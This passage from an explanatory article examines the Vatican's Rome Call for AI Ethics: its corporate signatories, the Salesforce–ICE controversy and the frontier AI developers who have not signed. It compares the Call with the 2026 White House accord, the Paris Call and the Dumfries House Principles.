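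This reply defends the customer relationship as normal but does not address what the AI would do, which is what the Rome Call covers. The Call takes no position on immigration enforcement, and software that helps an agency recruit staff raises the same questions about bias as any other hiring tool. The tip-line proposal is more troubling. Callers can be mistaken or malicious, and a system that sorted their reports could direct officers towards someone who would never learn why. The principle of impartiality applies to such a system, as does the 2020 text's passage on explaining the logic behind algorithmic decisions.

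The documents describe a sales pitch but do not establish that ICE bought or used the tip-line system. The Academy could therefore have decided in good faith that Salesforce had done nothing incompatible with the principles. Pegoraro and Niles did not mention the reports in the announcement of the signing. The Academy may have questioned the company privately, since the joining conditions do not require it to publish how it vets candidates.

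In February 2026, more than 1,400 Salesforce employees backed a letter asking Benioff to cancel all potential business with ICE, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026). They wrote that they were "deeply troubled" by the reports about hiring agents and vetting tips (HR Brew, *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment*, 2026). The immediate trigger was Benioff's joke to international employees at a company event that ICE agents were in the building monitoring them.

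### How companies come to sign

Very little is on the public record about how the Vatican recruits companies. The RenAIssance Foundation writes on its "Join Us" page that "we are seeking organizations", and an interested company can also come forward. The announcements about Qualcomm and Salesforce do not reveal who made the first approach.

As a condition of joining, signatories are asked to involve their partners as potential new members. The clearest example is IBM's work with the Pontifical Academy for Life on the Notre Dame summit of October 2022. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab hosted the summit, and Dario Gil of IBM gave the opening remarks at the signing ceremony, according to the lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The new signatories there were universities, however. Neither 2025 announcement credits an existing corporate signatory with bringing in the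 new one.

Earlier signatories may also help less directly to attract new ones, because a legal department is likely to find a pledge less risky when several well-known companies have already signed it without visible trouble. In June 2025 the Foundation listed Microsoft, IBM and Cisco as companies that Qualcomm was joining. In October it listed the same three companies and Qualcomm as those Salesforce was joining.

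Growth has still been slow. Two large technology companies signed in 2020, none from 2021 to 2023, one in 2024 and two in 2025, for a total of five in nearly seven years. This total excludes smaller firms such as ML cube, and organisations outside the technology industry such as Providence.

No large company appears to have joined since Salesforce. In early December 2026, the year's news on the RenAIssance Foundation's home page covered other activities, including cooperation agreements with the United Nations' University for Peace and, on 16 November, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The Foundation's news pages are incomplete: its list of press releases omits Cisco's signing, and the home page has no item on the Roya Institute, which joined in January 2026. A small firm could therefore have signed without any notice there, but a company the size of Qualcomm or Salesforce would be much harder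 to miss, because the Foundation announced both of those signatures on the day.

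## The AI developers that have not signed, to December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have signed the Rome Call. All three are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Meta, Amazon, Apple, the chip designer Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral AI, and leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek do not appear to have signed either. Microsoft and IBM, which also train their own models, signed on the first day.

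The only evidence that these companies have not signed is that nobody has announced a signature. In early December 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation's home page had news of Qualcomm and Salesforce signing, but not of any of the companies missing from the Call. The Foundation's Salesforce announcement also left Google and OpenAI out of its list of earlier signatories, which would have been odd if either had signed. A company could still have signed quietly, since the home page doesn't cover every new member. But the joining conditions require signatories to publicise the Call, so a company that kept its signature secret would be breaking them.

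Neither the Vatican nor the companies appear to have explained any of these absences. An outsider can't tell whether a particular company refused to sign, talked with the Foundation without reaching an agreement, or was never approached.

### Anthropic and the Pope's encyclical

Anthropic has worked with the Vatican but has not signed the Call. Its co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), on 25 May 2026. The encyclical is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

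Olah almost pulled out of the launch, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times. An advance copy alarmed him, particularly the Pope's position against AI consciousness, and he proposed removing Anthropic from the event. But he decided to support it despite the disagreement, because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. He had also been interested in whether imitating the sacrament of confession with an AI model could influence how the model understands itself.

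None of the Call's six principles deals with machine consciousness. A company could believe that its models might be conscious and still agree that they must be explainable, unbiased and secure. Olah's objection to the encyclical is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic thinks of the Call.

An encyclical is the Pope's own teaching and companies do not sign it, so Olah could appear at the launch while still disagreeing with part of the text. Companies join the Call by signing it, and its joining conditions offer no obvious way to sign with reservations.

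### Three pledges in the autumn of 2026

Most of the developers missing from the Call were involved in at least one other statement on AI between September and December 2026.

The White House accord came first. After a roundtable with President Trump in late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had set off the latest push for safety measures, and OpenAI was already facing a class action over the hack. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start".

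On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith, who had signed the Rome Call for Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Governments have published different lists of the Paris signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, with a note that the statement is still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are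 on both lists.

The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles III held in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed the ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed.

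It is unclear whether any company signed the principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) follows the BBC in calling several of the companies "signatories". But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the text has no list of signatories, and Ditchley does not claim that anyone signed. George Osborne of OpenAI said "we welcome" the principles, which expresses support but does not say that OpenAI signed them.

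| Company | Rome Call | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed, 2020 | No | Signed | Contributed |
| IBM | Signed, 2020 | No | No | Not named |
| Cisco | Signed, 2024 | No | No | Not named |
| Qualcomm | Signed, 2025 | No | No | Not named |
| Salesforce | Signed, 2025 | No | No | Not named |
| OpenAI | No signing announced | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
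| Anthropic | No signing announced | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| Google | No signing announced | Signed | No | Contributed |
| Meta | No signing announced | Signed | No | Not named |
| Amazon | No signing announced | No | No | Contributed |
| Apple | No signing announced | No | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | No signing announced | Signed | No | Contributed |
| xAI | No signing announced | Signed | No | Not named |
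| Mistral AI | No signing announced | No | Signed | Not named |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No signing announced | No | No | Not named |

Duball listed xAI, but news reports from December instead list SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. An entry of "not named" does not necessarily mean "no", because Ditchley mentions "other major technology companies" without identifying them.

Microsoft is the only large corporate signatory of the Rome Call that appears in any of the other three columns. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all three, so a general dislike of public pledges can't explain why they haven't signed the Call. Apple and the two Chinese companies appear in none, although the White House was very unlikely to invite a Chinese developer.

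OpenAI sent people to both of the King's events, although the King, like the Pope, has no power to regulate it. Frontier developers are evidently willing to discuss ethics with a host who cannot legislate, though they may have committed themselves to less at Buckingham Palace than Rome Call signatories do.

### How the subjects differ

The Dumfries House Principles are the closest of the three to the Rome Call. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one principle is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", which is similar to algorethics. Others cover the fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and better education for young and disadvantaged people. Education is also one of the Call's three areas.

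Ditchley's text also lists "practical implications" under each principle. According to Thesis9, one is that anyone affected by a very serious decision involving AI, for instance in health care or security, should be able to appeal to a human being. The traveller in Roberts's example, whom an algorithm keeps off a plane, would then have someone to appeal to. She might still get no explanation of why the system flagged her, which is the concern of the Call's transparency principle.

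The principles also go beyond the Call's 2020 text. Under them, developers should address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Thesis9 reports a warning about data centres that companies build without involving local communities.

The White House accord and the Paris Call are mostly about dangers from the models themselves. Under the accord, companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. The Paris text covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. Its developer signatories also commit to having ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The Rome Call has no equivalent shutdown commitment,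 and its principles of reliability and security are too general to imply one.

The Paris text does not address bias or discrimination, and neither do the four points of the White House accord as Duball describes them. A company could keep both pledges and still sell a hiring tool that rejected applicants because of their religion. That would break the Rome Call, so OpenAI and Anthropic have not taken on its commitments through these pledges.

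### What each text requires of a signer

The White House accord is the most definite on outside testing. All six companies are to hire external safety auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Rome Call does not provide for outside audits.

It is harder to tell what the Paris Call requires. Developers undertake to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already lets outsiders test its models would not have to change anything, and one that does not could argue that testing was inappropriate. The signers also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation. This commitment is much stronger, but it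 has no effect in a country without such standards.

The Paris signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare companies, which nobody can do with the reports that the Rome Call's signatories owe the Foundation. None of the ten Dumfries headings mentions testing.

Incident reporting is weaker in all three. The Paris signers say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but on specifics they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They do not specify which incidents a company must report, to whom, or how quickly.

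The four points of the White House accord do not include incident reporting, and the Dumfries headings do not cover it either. Signatories of the Rome Call are asked to report their initiatives but not their failures. In October, Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

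Only the White House accord has deadlines. The task force and the companies agreed on them on 3 December, two months after the signing, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). LaCasse gives the deadlines as 31 December 2026 for internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and independent review committees. In the new year, a journalist could ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor, which is a simpler check than any the Rome Call has allowed.

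None of the three has a known penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. LaCasse describes the new deadlines as binding but adds that any consequences of missing them are unknown. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth", according to Stanciuc. Ditchley writes that the Dumfries principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 notes that nobody checks whether companies follow them.

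Critics of voluntary pledges want laws instead. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm from AI was liability, regulation and changing the race between developers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Both objections apply at least as strongly to the Rome Call, which is also voluntary and sets no deadlines.

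### Does the Call need the frontier developers?

One view is that, without these developers, the Call has failed to reach the companies that matter most. A frontier developer decides what data to train a model on, how to test it and when to release it, and many other businesses then build products on it. A hospital that has signed the Call can test such a model, restrict its use or choose a different supplier, but it cannot retrain the model or make the developer explain how it works.

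The Hiroshima Addendum's rule on labelling AI-generated content makes the missing signatures more obvious, because the company whose model produces an image is best placed to label it. OpenAI and Google both offer popular image generators, and neither appears to have signed even the original Call.

The other view is that the Call was meant to give many kinds of organisation a common vocabulary. The RenAIssance Foundation describes its purpose as promoting a sense of responsibility "among organizations, governments, institutions and the private sector". The first signatories included a United Nations agency and an Italian minister, and universities, religious leaders and a hospital group joined later. These signatories buy, regulate, teach about or preach about AI, and some of their decisions matter as much to the public as a developer's do. For instance, the airport authority in Roberts's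 example decides whether a flagged traveller can speak to a person. If the Call aims to influence all these groups, counting the AI laboratories that signed is the wrong way to measure its success.

The second view fits the 2020 document better. Most of the text is about matters such as schooling and rights, and it predates the wide use of chatbots. This view also fits Benanti's hope that the Call would one day become unnecessary.

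It explains less convincingly how the Vatican has recruited companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google meet the joining conditions on size and impact as well as any other company. Paglia welcomed Qualcomm as "a key technology partner" in advancing AI globally. If a chip designer's reach made it a valuable signatory, the absence of the companies whose models run on such chips is a real gap, even for a project with broader aims.
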